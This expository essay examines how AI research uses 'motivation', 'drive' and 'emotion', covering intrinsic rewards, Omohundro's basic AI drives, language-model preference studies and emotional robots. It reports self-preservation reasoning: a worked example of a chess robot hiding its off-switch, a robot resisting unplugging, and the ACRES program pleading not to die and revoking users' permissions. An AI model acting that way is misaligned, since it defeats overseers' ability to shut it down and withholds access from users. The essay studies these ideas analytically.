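As in the human sense, "motivation" here ranks an agent's goals and explains why the agent has them. It can be based on something like a bodily need, such as keeping a battery charged, but it doesn't have to be, as with greed. It involves no felt urge, and satisfying it only means lowering a number. The terms also conflict with Rao and Georgeff's. In their 1995 paper, an instruction to land an aircraft at 19:00 is a desire, but Luck and d'Inverno would call it a goal, because they use "desires" for the kind of thing that generates goals.

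### Intrinsic motivation as an extra reward

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, where a reward is simply a number. Rewards can be rare. A program in a maze may earn nothing until it finds the exit, and until then it has little to learn from. Researchers therefore often add a second reward that the program calculates for itself. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, give the usual formula:

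rₜ = rₜᵉ + β rₜⁱ

Here rₜ is the total reward at step t, rₜᵉ is the extrinsic reward from the environment, rₜⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β is the weight on the intrinsic reward.

Suppose a robot earns an extrinsic reward of 1 for reaching its charger, and β is 0.6. Its intrinsic reward for entering a room is 1 divided by the number of times it has entered that room, including the current visit. The robot can take two steps to the charger along a familiar corridor, where the intrinsic reward has shrunk to almost nothing, or two steps into a wing it has never seen.

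| Trip | Step 1 | Step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar corridor to the charger | 0 + 0.6 × 0 = 0 | 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 1 | 1 |
| New wing, first visit | 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 1.2 |
| New wing, second visit | 0 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.3 | 0 + 0.6 × ½ = 0.3 | 0.6 |

A robot that maximises the total explores the new wing once and then goes to the charger. If β were 0.4, the first visit would be worth only 0.8, and the robot would go straight to the charger.

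This bonus rewards novelty. Other designs reward prediction error, so the agent seeks out whatever it predicts badly. Such an agent can get stuck in front of a television showing static, because it can never learn to predict the next image. Hou and colleagues instead reward *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error after the agent updates its model of the world. If its error for the static stays at 5 after the update, the bonus is zero, and if its error for an unfamiliar corridor falls from 5 to 3, the bonus is 2. Hou and colleagues report that agents using this method explored more of a simulated maze than those using the alternatives, and earned more extrinsic reward in Atari games with added noise.

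Researchers call all these kinds of agent "curious", although one would keep watching the static and another would leave. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) lists several more quantities that researchers have used, including confidence and compression progress. It also notes that some agents use only intrinsic reward and ignore any reward from the environment. A textbook-length survey, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes another family of methods that reward an agent for mastering skills or achieving novel goals.

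The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology, where it means doing something for its "inherent satisfactions". *Intrinsic Motivation in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) quotes this phrase from the founders of self-determination theory. The technical version keeps the idea of exploring without an external reward but drops the satisfaction. It also blurs the contrast between doing something for its own sake and doing it for a reward. In Hou and colleagues' method, the learning algorithm receives only the total reward, so a point for novelty counts the same as a point for winning. Designers usually add the novelty bonus because it helps the agent earn more extrinsic reward later. A person who takes up crosswords only to get promoted is not intrinsically motivated, though the comparison is imperfect because the agent's further purpose belongs to its designer.

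*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) distinguishes "intrinsic" from "internal". A motivation can originate inside the agent and still be extrinsic if the outcome comes from the environment. By that test, a bodily need such as hunger, Cañamero's central example of a motivation, would be internal but extrinsic.

### Drives that no one built in

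Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, used "drive" for a tendency that the designer need not build in. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems of any design would share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". They would try to improve themselves, preserve their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources.

His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win games after someone switches it off, so if it can predict this, it has a reason to prevent the shutdown. Suppose it would win 1,000 games if it kept running, and there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off before it wins any. Doing nothing is worth 500 games on average. If hiding the switch takes as long as winning 5 games and cuts the chance to 10%, hiding it is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 5 = 895. The robot therefore hides the switch, although nobody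 gave it a drive to survive.

Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk based on the paper, calls these characteristics "analogous to human drives". The analogy holds in one respect. As his *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains, human and animal drives are also tendencies that creatures act on unless something opposes them. But hunger has a comfortable range and fades after a meal, whereas Omohundro expects systems to keep acquiring resources because more resources help with almost any goal. Hunger also pushes an animal to eat whether or not it has worked out that it needs food. The chess robot has no bodily need, felt urge or satisfaction, and protects itself only because self-protection serves its goal.

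In 2008 Omohundro defined drives as tendencies, which are facts about how systems behave. In 2013 he still called them tendencies but also identified them with "instrumental subgoals", which are aims a system develops as means to its main goal. These definitions differ, because a system could tend to avoid being switched off without representing survival as an aim. His use of the term may have drifted slightly, or he may have meant the same thing throughout.

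Later writers used other terms for Omohundro's drives. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, restate them as incentives to pursue useful subgoals, and describe the earlier arguments as "primarily philosophical". The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis, a name that does not suggest a bodily urge such as hunger. He uses "motivation" mainly for an agent's final goals, whereas Omohundro's drives concern the means of achieving goals.

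### Motivational models

In one branch of software design, a motivational model is a diagram that a project team draws before building anything. It lists what a system should do, what qualities it should have, and how people should feel when they use it. Sterling and Marshall (2022), in *Humans are not rational; artificial agents are not emotional*, explain why the model needs to include feelings with a story about Sterling's mother, Ruth. After Ruth had a fall, her children insisted that she use an emergency alarm, and she complained that they were making her wear a cowbell. The software company had never required that older users feel independent and cared for.

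The wishes and feelings in such a diagram belong to the users. Sterling and Marshall insist that feeling empowered is a property of a person and not of software. A banking app, for example, should *be* secure, which requires encryption, and should also *feel* secure, which may require a professional appearance. Nothing in the diagram describes a motivation of the program, and much of it doesn't describe anyone's motivation, since encryption is a technical requirement. The diagrams developed from what software engineers call goal models, and the older name describes them better.

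The choice of name is awkward in this paper because Sterling and Marshall themselves complain that people lump affect, motivation and basic drives such as hunger together as emotions. They also agree with Scheutz that researchers label behaviour as emotional too readily. But they list "desirability" as an emotion, although it is normally a property of the thing desired, and this weakens their complaint. They say that in their experience exact definitions of emotion are unnecessary, and they can find out that an old woman hates her alarm without precise categories.

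They also doubt that BDI agents have any basis in psychology. As an example, they describe a student who modelled pedestrians as BDI agents with desires to shop or browse and found that the architecture did not easily capture how people walk. One simulation can't show that the architecture is wrong about human desire. Rao and Georgeff also designed it to control systems under time pressure, and it doesn't need to resemble people to do that.

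### Preferences in language models

Recent studies attribute preferences to language models on the basis of their choices. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and told them to choose one and do it. The paper defines a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another, which allows it to set aside whether models are conscious or feel pleasure.

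In one experiment, the models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Many models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks requiring the same amount of text, and the gap tended to be wider in more capable models. Wang and colleagues call this "tedium aversion". The term refers here to a difference in how often models chose the shorter version, though in a person it would imply boredom.

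In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most questions came from Quora, but the researchers wrote 20 to fit text that models had produced when told to write anything they liked. Nearly every model preferred these questions to all the other kinds, which Wang and colleagues call "leisure"-seeking. Leisure usually means time off from work, but these models were still answering questions. They may have preferred the 20 questions because those called for the kind of text they already tended to produce.

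Making the models do the chosen task guards against answers that have no consequences. A human who chooses the longer list of words has to do more tedious work, but it is unclear whether a model is any worse off for doing so. The procedure therefore shows more about what models will do than about what matters to them. Wang and colleagues also suggest that training objectives don't easily explain many of the preferences, partly because developers often reward models for doing tedious work. But people write a great deal about hating such work, and a model trained on their writing could learn the pattern from it.

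*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what some of Anthropic's models said with what they did. The researchers first asked each model what it would like to talk about. The model then explored four virtual rooms containing letters on its stated interests, coding problems, repetitive tasks, or criticism of the model. Costs and rewards were also added to see whether they changed the model's choices. The models' behaviour often matched their stated interests, but more closely for some models and conditions than for others. The researchers caution that their results are not strong evidence of preferences on more demanding views of what a preference is, which may require consciousness or a particular internal structure.

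*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) asked models to choose between assets with different expected returns and risks. The choices were almost perfectly transitive, meaning that a model that chose A over B and B over C almost always chose A over C. This suggests that the models choose assets consistently, but consistency may be easier when each option consists of two numbers. Wang and colleagues cite another 2026 study that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences. They also cite work from 2025 that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they take, so stated values are a poor guide to behaviour.

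Like human preferences, these preferences guide choices and vary in strength. The studies did not measure whether the models felt desire or satisfaction, and the models have no bodily need for one question rather than another.

### "The robot wants to recharge"

Suppose an office robot's battery is nearly flat. Its only objectives are to deliver letters, and it has used the charger hundreds of times. Whether it wants to recharge depends on what "wants" means.

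| Sense | "The robot wants to recharge" is true if | Verdict for this robot |
|---|---|---|
| BDI goal (1991) | It recharges in every goal-accessible world | No, even if it believes that deliveries require a charge |
| Goal-generating motivation | It has adopted recharging as a goal because this best serves its motivations | Yes, if its designer gave it a strong enough hunger that depends on the battery |
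| Intrinsic motivation | Recharging earns it an intrinsic reward | No, because the charger is neither new nor informative |
| Basic AI drive | Recharging serves its goals and nothing counteracts the tendency | Yes, if it can foresee that a flat battery will stop its deliveries |
| Motivational model | The sentence is not about the robot, but the staff may want to feel sure that their letters will arrive | None |
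| Revealed preference | It reliably chooses recharging over the alternatives on offer | Unknown until someone offers it the choice |

None of these conditions requires the robot to feel anything, so concluding that it has a felt wish to recharge requires a further assumption. The differences also matter in practice. An engineer could delete the hunger variable and truthfully say that the robot no longer has a drive to recharge, in Breazeal's sense of "drive". But if the robot can plan, it may still head for the charger and resist anyone who tries to unplug it.

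## Can emotions be told apart from motivations at all?

Breazeal and Cañamero disagreed about how emotions relate to motivations. Deleting a robot's hunger variable removes one of its drives, but whether deleting its fear variable would also remove a motivation depends on that relationship. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about it too. Some count emotions as a kind of motivation, and others treat them as separate states that depend on motivations. Others put both into a wider class, or doubt that either category belongs in science.

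### Emotions as readiness to act

Frightened people tend to run or hide, and angry people tend to attack. This link with action is the main reason for counting emotions as motivations. The psychologist Nico Frijda, who developed the idea furthest, identified emotions in 1986 with "states of action readiness", each directed at a particular goal. Fear, for example, is a readiness to avoid something in order to stay safe, and running, hiding and freezing can all serve that goal. Tappolet (2025) explains in *Foundations of Emotion* that, on this view, emotions differ from other tendencies to act because they are urgent. Emotions usually take precedence, often by interrupting whatever the person was doing. She finds it plausible that this explains why people act on their emotions hastily and with limited information.

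Some emotions don't seem to make people ready to act. The winner of a race can be overjoyed without being inclined to do anything in particular, and grief tends to make people less active. Defenders of the theory reply that joy has the very general goal of relating to the world, and grief the goal of not relating to it. But goals this general hardly predict what anyone will do. Tappolet doubts that this reply works for regret, which concerns a past nobody can change, or for compassion for the fictional Anna Karenina.

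Emotions are also hard to tell apart on this theory. People protect themselves by avoiding both what frightens them and what disgusts them. We could distinguish fear as protection against danger and disgust as protection against contamination, but only if the person sees the thing as dangerous or contaminated. The emotion would then involve an evaluation as well as a readiness to act.

Tappolet also raises an objection based on *direction of fit*. A belief should change if it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to match it. If emotions were motivations, they should work like desires. But when someone is afraid of a harmless spider, the fear is mistaken and should change. Wanting a sandwich does not seem to be mistaken in this way. Some theorists answer that emotions have both directions of fit, which preserves the link between emotion and action but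 concedes that emotions are not only motivations.

In a paper for AISB's *Agents that Want and Like*, the 2005 symposium chaired by Cañamero, the psychiatrist George Ainslie accepts that emotions motivate people but denies that they are simply automatic reactions. He proposes that emotions, including involuntary and unpleasant ones, compete for reward in a single internal marketplace. His argument relies on evidence that people discount future rewards *hyperbolically*, which means that a reward loses value steeply over a short delay and more slowly over a long one. A brief, imminent reward can therefore temporarily outweigh larger ones that the person usually prefers. If Ainslie is right, an emotion can be both a motive and something a person has a motive for, which blurs the boundary between emotion and motivation.

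### Concerns and how they fare

Several of these problems disappear if emotions are separate from motivations but depend on them. On this view, an agent has *concerns*, Frijda's word for deep needs such as staying alive, and its emotions signal how well those concerns are being met. Regret then doesn't need to come with an action, because it signals harm that has already happened. Fear can be mistaken because an agent can feel it when the concern isn't under threat.

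Moffat, Frijda and Phaf, in *Analysis of a model of emotions*, give an example that supports separating emotions from motivations. An animal that needs food becomes hungry and looks for some. If it finds none, it may at first become angry or more determined, and later frustrated, depressed and finally despairing. If someone then offers it food, it feels enormous relief. Its emotions have changed several times, although it may feel no hungrier than when it set out, so a single variable could not represent both hunger and emotion.

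If an emotion registers how a concern is faring, then hunger is an emotion, because it arises when an animal's need for food is unmet. To classify hunger as a motivation instead, we need another way to distinguish it from frustration at finding no food. Moffat and colleagues found the same problem when they examined a program built on Frijda's theory.

### How ACRES separated its emotions from its other goals

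The program was ACRES, short for Artificial Concern REalization System, which Swagerman described in a 1987 dissertation at the University of Amsterdam. ACRES was an interface to a database. It had a ranked list of concerns, and the ones that Moffat and colleagues discuss are, from most to least important:

- staying alive
- getting prompt input from the user
- getting accurate input
- getting varied input
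- answering the user's queries
- turning debugging on or off

When an event matched one of these concerns strongly enough, ACRES sent that concern's reaction to its planner, which produced a response. Complaints and praise appeared in capital letters to mark them as emotional. Users who ignored the complaints lost permission first to change the database and then to read it.

In one session, the user kept switching debugging off when it was already off, sometimes after a long pause, and ignored the program's complaints. When the user asked for its last emotion, the program reported self-hatred at 89%, anger at 88% and disgust at 79%. When given a command to end the session, it responded with a plea not to let it die.

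Moffat and colleagues noticed that ACRES's emotional messages were always about slow, inaccurate or boring input, and never about the queries themselves. In the source code, they found that the top four concerns counted as emotional and the bottom two did not, "simply because they fall below an arbitrary threshold value". If the programmer had set the threshold one place lower, answering a query would have become emotional, with no other change to the program. Moffat and colleagues concluded that the model makes no theoretical distinction between emotional behaviour and other motivated behaviour.

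Frijda co-wrote the paper, so this was not a hostile reading of his theory. But the finding covers only one program, and another programmer might have drawn the line differently. Still, if emotions differ from other motivations mainly in how urgently they take over, a programmer has to decide how much urgency is enough to count as an emotion. ACRES used importance instead of urgency and ran into a similar problem.

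The paper then proposes a better distinction. When something threatens a concern, the agent first tries its usual, fairly unthinking response. If that works, the agent was motivated but not emotional. An emotion arises only if the response fails, if the agent predicts or strongly suspects that it will fail, or if the agent sees that it has little control. The emotion then rouses the whole system to deal with the problem. On this account, a hungry animal that goes to its usual feeding place and eats is only motivated, but it becomes emotional if the feeding place is empty.

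This proposal explains the animal's relief well and gives emotions a function that motivations don't already have. It explains fear less well. A pedestrian who jumps back from a speeding car is using a habitual response that works, yet most people would say she was frightened. She might count as emotional because she had little control over the car, but then lack of control, rather than the failure of the usual response, would distinguish emotion from motivation. The proposal also treats emotion as using a lot of resources, and Moffat and colleagues suggest that in a computer the crudest measure of mental effort is processing time. By that measure, a chess program that spends a long time computing how to save its queen would be emotional.

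The new definition came from an analysis of ACRES, yet it excludes the states that the program reported. ACRES had almost no memory and could not check whether its complaints had worked, so it repeated the same short plan whenever the same situation arose and never detected that a habitual response had failed. The state it called anger would therefore be an ordinary motivation under the new definition.

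### Belief-like and desire-like states

In *The Architectural Basis of Affective States and Processes* (2005), Sloman, Ron Chrisley and Scheutz instead classify states by the part they play in controlling an agent. The function of a *belief-like* state is to track how things are, while the function of a *desire-like* state is to get the agent to change something or keep it as it is. In a thermostat, the temperature reading is belief-like and the target setting is desire-like. They use desire-like states to define a broad class of affective states, which includes both emotions and motivations.

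These definitions resemble the two directions of fit, but they apply to mechanisms whether or not the system has experiences. A researcher who knows what each part of a robot is for can classify the robot's states without first deciding which ones to call "emotions". In Arkin's robot mantis, for example, hunger is desire-like because its function is to get the robot to approach prey.

Fear in the same robot is harder to classify. Its value is high when a predator is in view and zero otherwise, so it tracks a fact about the world, but it also keeps the robot still. The same number is therefore both belief-like and desire-like. A state can have two functions, so this overlap isn't a mistake in the scheme, but it means that the scheme describes what a state does more reliably than it sorts states into separate categories.

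A larger difficulty is that hunger and fear both belong to the affective class, so the distinction between belief-like and desire-like states cannot be used to tell them apart. Identifying emotions requires a further criterion, such as Sloman's idea of one part of a system disrupting another. The approach also depends on knowing what a state is for. A robot's designer can usually say, but the purpose of a state that a network acquired in training is much less clear.

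### Testing the criteria on five states

People who distinguish emotions from motivations usually point to a feature they think only one of them has. We can test these features on hunger, curiosity, fear, boredom and surprise. Most researchers would want a criterion to classify hunger as a motivation and fear as an emotion. Surprise appears in standard lists of basic emotions, although it isn't clearly pleasant or unpleasant. Curiosity and boredom are disputed, so a criterion could reasonably classify them as either.

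| Criterion | Hunger | Curiosity | Fear | Boredom | Surprise | Unwelcome answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions have an object | Emotion, if food is its object | Emotion | Emotion | Depends on the case | Emotion | Hunger is an emotion |
| Emotions are brief | Motivation, except for a pang | Depends on the case | Depends on the case | Usually motivation | Emotion | Weeks of fear are not an emotion |
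| Motivations come from a bodily need | Motivation | Emotion | Emotion | Emotion | Emotion | Ambition is an emotion |
| Emotions interrupt ongoing action | Emotion, when strong | Depends on the case | Usually emotion | Depends on the case | Emotion | Hunger turns into an emotion as it grows |
| Emotions have a felt quality | Emotion | Emotion | Emotion, if conscious | Emotion | Emotion | Hunger is an emotion, but unconscious fear is not |
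| Emotions arise when the usual response fails | Motivation while food is easy to find | Motivation if a quick look settles it | Motivation if escape is easy | Motivation if a new activity cures it | Emotion | A narrow escape may involve no fear |

The criterion that emotions have objects works well against theories that reduce emotions to bodily feelings. Tappolet points out that a person who meets a bear is afraid of the bear, not of her own racing heart. But hunger also seems to have an object, which is food. Requiring a particular object, such as this bear rather than food in general, would exclude some hunger, but not a craving for one particular sandwich. Boredom raises the opposite problem, because people can be bored by a lecture or bored without an object.

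Emotions are also hard to tell apart from motivations by how long they last, although this criterion seems simpler. Someone waiting for a medical test result can be afraid for weeks. Tappolet distinguishes an emotional disposition from an occurrence, so a woman who fears dogs is not experiencing fear when no dog is around. Weeks of fear might then be a series of short episodes, but a day of hunger might equally be a series of pangs, and duration would no longer separate the two. In a machine, a state can also be brief merely because of a limitation in the design. ACRES could be "angry" one minute and "happy" the next, which Moffat and colleagues blame partly on its lack of memory.

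If motivations are defined by bodily need, hunger is a motivation and fear is an emotion, as expected, which may be why Cañamero could use this criterion for a simulated newborn. It works badly for agents with wishes that don't start in the body, because it counts curiosity and the wish for a promotion as emotions. Most of Breazeal's drives, including the social drive, would also have to be reclassified as emotions.

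The criterion that emotions interrupt ongoing action comes closest to Frijda's idea of urgency. Moffat and colleagues say that an important concern should divert an agent from a less important task, and that two equally important demands should at least cause distraction. Sloman considers such distraction especially typical of emotion. But strong hunger also distracts people from writing letters. In any agent that ranks its goals, a goal that ranks high enough will interrupt the others, so this criterion can reduce to a threshold like the one in ACRES.

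Felt quality doesn't separate the five states, since people can feel all of them. Using it as a criterion for emotion also rules out unconscious fear. LeDoux would accept that, but those who think emotions can occur without awareness would not. The criterion can't be applied to a robot until someone has settled whether the robot feels anything.

Boredom and surprise show how much a classification can depend on the system's design. In Breazeal's robot, boredom is one end of the stimulation drive. In ACRES it counts as emotional, because varied input ranks above the threshold. ACRES could not be surprised because it made no predictions. Moffat and colleagues argue that an agent can be surprised only if it expected something else, and that greater confidence in the expectation leads to greater surprise. Their account does not require the agent to want anything, so surprise may be the hardest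 of the five to treat as a kind of motivation.

Combining criteria helps distinguish emotions from motivations. If an emotion must interrupt ongoing action and must not come from a bodily need, hunger is a motivation and sudden fear is an emotion. But the panic of someone who can't breathe comes from a bodily need, and few people would deny that it is an emotion. Under the same criteria, curiosity about a noise downstairs would count as an emotion, but the curiosity that keeps someone reading about the Hittites for thirty years probably would not. We should expect such results if emotion is a cluster concept, as Scheutz thinks.

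### Doing without the categories

The criteria may fail because no single difference separates emotions from motivations. Tappolet notes how little religious awe, rage, regret and nostalgia seem to have in common. Some researchers conclude that emotion is not a *natural kind*, a category that supports interesting scientific generalisations. Tappolet adds that this follows only if nobody can find a theory that unifies the category, and she recommends starting with clear cases such as fear, anger and disgust.

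Motivation has drawn similar criticism. Murayama and Jach's *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior* (2024), a target article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, criticises explaining complex behaviour by naming a motivation for it. Its main example is the "need for competence", which psychologists use to explain why people explore, practise and seek positive feedback. Saying that people explore because they need to master their surroundings may predict further behaviour, but it does not explain what the need is or how it produces exploration. Murayama and Jach call this the *black-box problem*.

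Murayama and Jach use a model of how people look for information to show how one might explain the processes behind a motivation. An agent notices a gap in its knowledge and estimates how rewarding it would be to fill it. If the estimate is high enough, the agent looks for the information, and finding it brings a reward that makes similar information more attractive. The new knowledge then reveals further gaps, so the search continues. Such an agent would behave as if it had a need for competence, although no part of the model represents one. Murayama and Jach regard the need as a label that people apply to regular patterns in behaviour and experience.

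They are less critical of hunger as a concept. Following earlier work, they treat it as a change in how much an outcome is worth, so that food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. They admit that their own model still assumes something like a motivation to seek rewarding information. They also warn that adding a "bonus" to the value of a behaviour does not explain where the behaviour comes from, even if the model is mathematical. This warning applies to the intrinsic rewards of curious machines. If a designer adds a reward for novelty and the robot seeks novelty, the bonus explains the robot's behaviour but not why novelty should be worth anything.

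Murayama and Jach think it matters little where motivation ends and emotion begins once someone has described the processes correctly. Their reading of Frijda suggests why the categories cause trouble. They list his 1986 book among theories that place motivation under emotion, whereas Tappolet presents it as the most developed case for emotions as motivational states. Frijda later helped write the ACRES paper, which separates emotion from motivation.

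Among the published replies, Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, argues that motivations are real causes. On a common view of causation, A causes B if intervening on A is an effective way to change B. Changing how thirsty people are changes how much they drink, and Scarantino thinks the same holds for the need for competence and exploration. He adds that a detailed explanation doesn't stop a more general one from being causal. Otherwise, Murayama and Jach's own computational processes wouldn't be causes either, since physics can explain them in more detail, and perhaps only subatomic particles would cause anything.

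Scarantino also compares water with air. Both are everyday categories, but chemists can generalise about water because it is all H₂O, while air is too mixed. Critics of emotion concepts say that those concepts resemble air. Scarantino argues that Murayama and Jach give no evidence that motivations resemble air too, and that they concede that motivations help to predict behaviour. But he thinks the need for competence is too broad, because it covers both a student choosing a university subject and a rat exploring a maze.

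In *Response to the critiques (and encouragements) on our critique of motivation constructs*, Murayama and Jach (2025) agree that motivations are useful for prediction, but compare them to useful fictions such as the equator or the average person, which don't directly cause anything. They also question how anyone could intervene on the need for competence itself. Researchers can change how teachers behave and measure the effect on pupils, but it is much harder to show that the effect came about through that need.

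Scarantino has the better argument about levels of explanation, since a general cause is still a cause after someone describes its parts. But his test requires researchers to know what they are intervening on, and for broad motivations they often don't. Neither side has shown that "motivation" as a whole resembles water. The exchange supports narrow terms such as "thirst" more than the general term "motivation".

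André and Baumeister (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Motivation needs cognition but is not just about cognition*. They argue that rewards are rewarding only because people want and like them. According to Murayama and Jach's response, André and Baumeister also hold that rewards can't appeal to computers, which are not sentient and so lack motivation. If so, neither Breazeal's robot nor ACRES had any motivations to tell apart from emotions. Murayama and Jach reply that computational processes must underlie the feeling of finding something appealing, unless we accept that mind and body are separate. That may be right about people, but it does not show that a number called "reward" appeals to the machine that calculates it.

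Scarantino's test is easier to run on a program than on a person. A researcher could hold the anger unit in Breazeal's robot at zero activation, leave the robot's drives alone, and see what changed. An agent built on Murayama and Jach's model would have no separate "need for competence" to switch off, but a researcher could change how much reward it gets from information.

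## Does separating emotions from motivations make systems comparable?

A researcher who holds a robot's anger unit at zero learns what the unit does in that robot, but may learn nothing about the anger units in other robots. Suppose every robot builder had adopted Cañamero's division in 1997, treating motivations as needs and emotions as responses to significant events, and two laboratories then reported that fear helps a robot learn. Readers could compare the reports only if both laboratories meant the same thing by "fear", showed which of their robot's variables fit that definition, and used the same task or measure. A 20% improvement in one maze may be worth more or less than a 30% improvement in another.

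Separating emotions from motivations meets at most part of the first condition. It stops anyone from calling hunger an emotion, but it leaves open what fear is. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, which covers 52 papers, lists very different conditions under which researchers have called an agent afraid:

- It is in pain.
- It is homesick and low on energy.
- It is in a place where it once learned to expect a very bad outcome.
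- It predicts that things will turn out worse than it had expected.
- Its punishments are increasing.
- It has failed to cooperate while the other agents cooperated.

Many people would call the last of these guilt. A researcher could accept any of the six and still keep emotions apart from drives, but a result about one is not evidence about the other five. Defining fear through appraisals would not solve the problem, because researchers also compute appraisals in different ways. The survey found that an agent's "control" over its situation could depend on how often it had visited a place, whether obstacles were absent, or how often it had succeeded.

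### Anger in AIBO and EMOBOT

Separating drives from emotions can do little to make systems comparable, as two robots designed this way show. Both appear in *An Emotion Theory Approach to Artificial Emotion Systems for Robots* (Scheuring and Agah, 2014), a survey that applies the same ten questions to 14 systems.

Sony's robot dog AIBO, which Arkin and colleagues described in 2003, has six internal variables: nourishment, moisture, bladder distension, tiredness, curiosity and affection. The controller converts them into a point in a space whose axes are pleasantness, arousal and confidence. Six emotions have fixed positions in this space, and the one nearest this point becomes the current emotion. That emotion then influences which action the robot chooses to satisfy its current drive. Arkin generally counts emotions as motivations, but this design separates them from the drives.

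EMOBOT, a wheeled robot by Goerke, has four drives (hunger, fatigue, homesickness and curiosity), each of which runs from −1 to 1 and is in balance at 0. It also has four emotions (fear, anger, boredom and happiness). The controller computes each emotion from the state of the drives, other emotions and earlier emotional states. The emotions give the robot a signal it can learn from, much like a reward.

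EMOBOT and AIBO can both be "angry", but one robot's anger has no obvious translation into the other's. EMOBOT's anger depends on hunger, homesickness and high energy together, while AIBO's arises from any combination of its six variables that falls nearest to the position for anger. The variables themselves differ, since AIBO has no homesickness and EMOBOT lacks a confidence axis. AIBO's anger also affects what the robot does now, whereas EMOBOT's affects what it learns to do later, so a ten-minute test would miss most of the effect of EMOBOT's anger.

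The designers also aimed for different kinds of success. AIBO was supposed to behave in ways its owners would find natural and engaging. According to Scheuring and Agah, Goerke gave evidence only that a robot with emotions behaved in interestingly varied ways, not that the emotions were beneficial in themselves. The reports therefore provide no basis for judging which robot's anger is more useful, even though both systems make the distinction between emotions and motivations that Breazeal and Cañamero disagreed about.

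### Happiness and "hedonic value"

Agents can also be comparable when their designers use different words. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* gives an example. Salichs and Malfaz (2012) called their agent happy when its well-being rose and unhappy when it fell. Cos and colleagues (2013) used "hedonic value", which sounds more like economics than emotion, for the same kind of change.

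In the survey's notation, each bodily variable h has a preferred value h\*, and θ is the weight of that variable. The total drive D is the weighted sum of the distances from the preferred values:

D = θ₁|h₁\* − h₁| + θ₂|h₂\* − h₂| + … + θₙ|hₙ\* − hₙ|

Well-being is a constant K minus the total drive, so the change in well-being from one moment to the next is simply the fall in the total drive:

(K − D now) − (K − D before) = D before − D now

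Suppose an agent's preferred levels of energy and water are both 10, its current levels are 4 and 7, and energy has twice the weight of water. Its total drive is 2 × 6 + 1 × 3 = 15. Eating raises its energy to 8 and lowers its total drive to 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7. Salichs and Malfaz would call the agent happy, and Cos and colleagues would give it a hedonic value of 8. If its energy then drops to 7, its total drive rises to 9. Salichs and Malfaz would now call the agent unhappy, and Cos and colleagues would give it a hedonic value of −2.

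The two research groups gave their agents different needs, so their published scores can't be compared directly. But the formula shows that a fair test would require giving both agents the same needs, weights and surroundings. A reader who thinks hedonic value isn't an emotion could still run that test. Comparing the agents depends much more on matching these variables than on their designers agreeing where motivation ends and emotion begins.

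### Defining an emotion by its role in an architecture

Scheutz proposes a different way to meet the first condition. He argues that most mental concepts presuppose a certain architecture. For example, a system can't forget something unless it has a memory that stored it. Disappointment requires more, because an agent must be able to think of possible futures, assess how likely or desirable they are, and compare them with what actually happens.

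If we define emotions by familiar human examples, such as shame or anxiety, we may restrict them to creatures built much like us and rule out whatever kind of fear an insect has. Scheutz therefore wants definitions that state what an emotion does, relative to a class of architectures. A schema describes the components that all members of the class share, though each may build them differently. The researcher then has to show that these components, or the processes they make possible, can support the emotion. A system has the emotion if and only if its architecture is an instance of the schema.

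That last step can't be literally true, because people always have the architecture for disappointment but are only occasionally disappointed. Scheutz must mean that such a system is *capable* of disappointment. A definition of when it is actually disappointed would also have to specify which process is taking place.

Whether a system counts as having an emotion also depends on the class of architectures for which the emotion is defined. A program might expect a reward of 10 and receive 4, with no further reward to come. Its prediction error is 4 − 10 = −6, and several researchers have identified such negative errors with unhappiness. By Scheutz's account, the program is not disappointed, because it has a single number for what it expects and doesn't consider possible futures. Another researcher could define disappointment for every architecture that compares a prediction with an outcome,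 and the program would then count as disappointed. Scheutz gives no rule for choosing between these classes, but his method helps researchers see that they disagree about whether disappointment requires imagining alternatives.

The method also needs an agreed vocabulary for architectures, and Sloman pointed out in 2004 that there was none. He had used "deliberative" for systems that can compare plans with several steps, until he met people who applied it to a neural network that simply selects the strongest signal. Two researchers could therefore define fear for "deliberative architectures" and mean very different machines. Sloman still expects mental concepts to become more precise as theories of the architectures behind them improve. The same happened in physics with force and mass, which are defined partly through their relation to each other.

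*Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) also defines emotion by its function, as a control architecture that helps an agent select actions under uncertainty, whether or not the agent is conscious. The proposed design combines emotional labels from remembered events with emotions that arise from current needs. Readers can look for this function in a system, but it is very broad. Hunger also helps an animal decide what to do, so the definition would cover much of what Cañamero calls motivation. Borotschnig presents the design as a thought experiment, so the common task still has to be found.

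### Five questions about a state called "hate"

Breazeal's paper answered only some of the five questions that Scheutz would ask anyone who claims that a system has an emotion. EBDI, a system that Jiang, Vidal and Huhns published in 2007, is another good test case for these questions. Its agents try to cover holes with tiles in a simulated world, and they can send each other information about where things are. As Scheuring and Agah describe it, an agent's "hate" for another agent increases whenever the other gives it false information and decreases whenever the information is true, while its "thankfulness" does the opposite.

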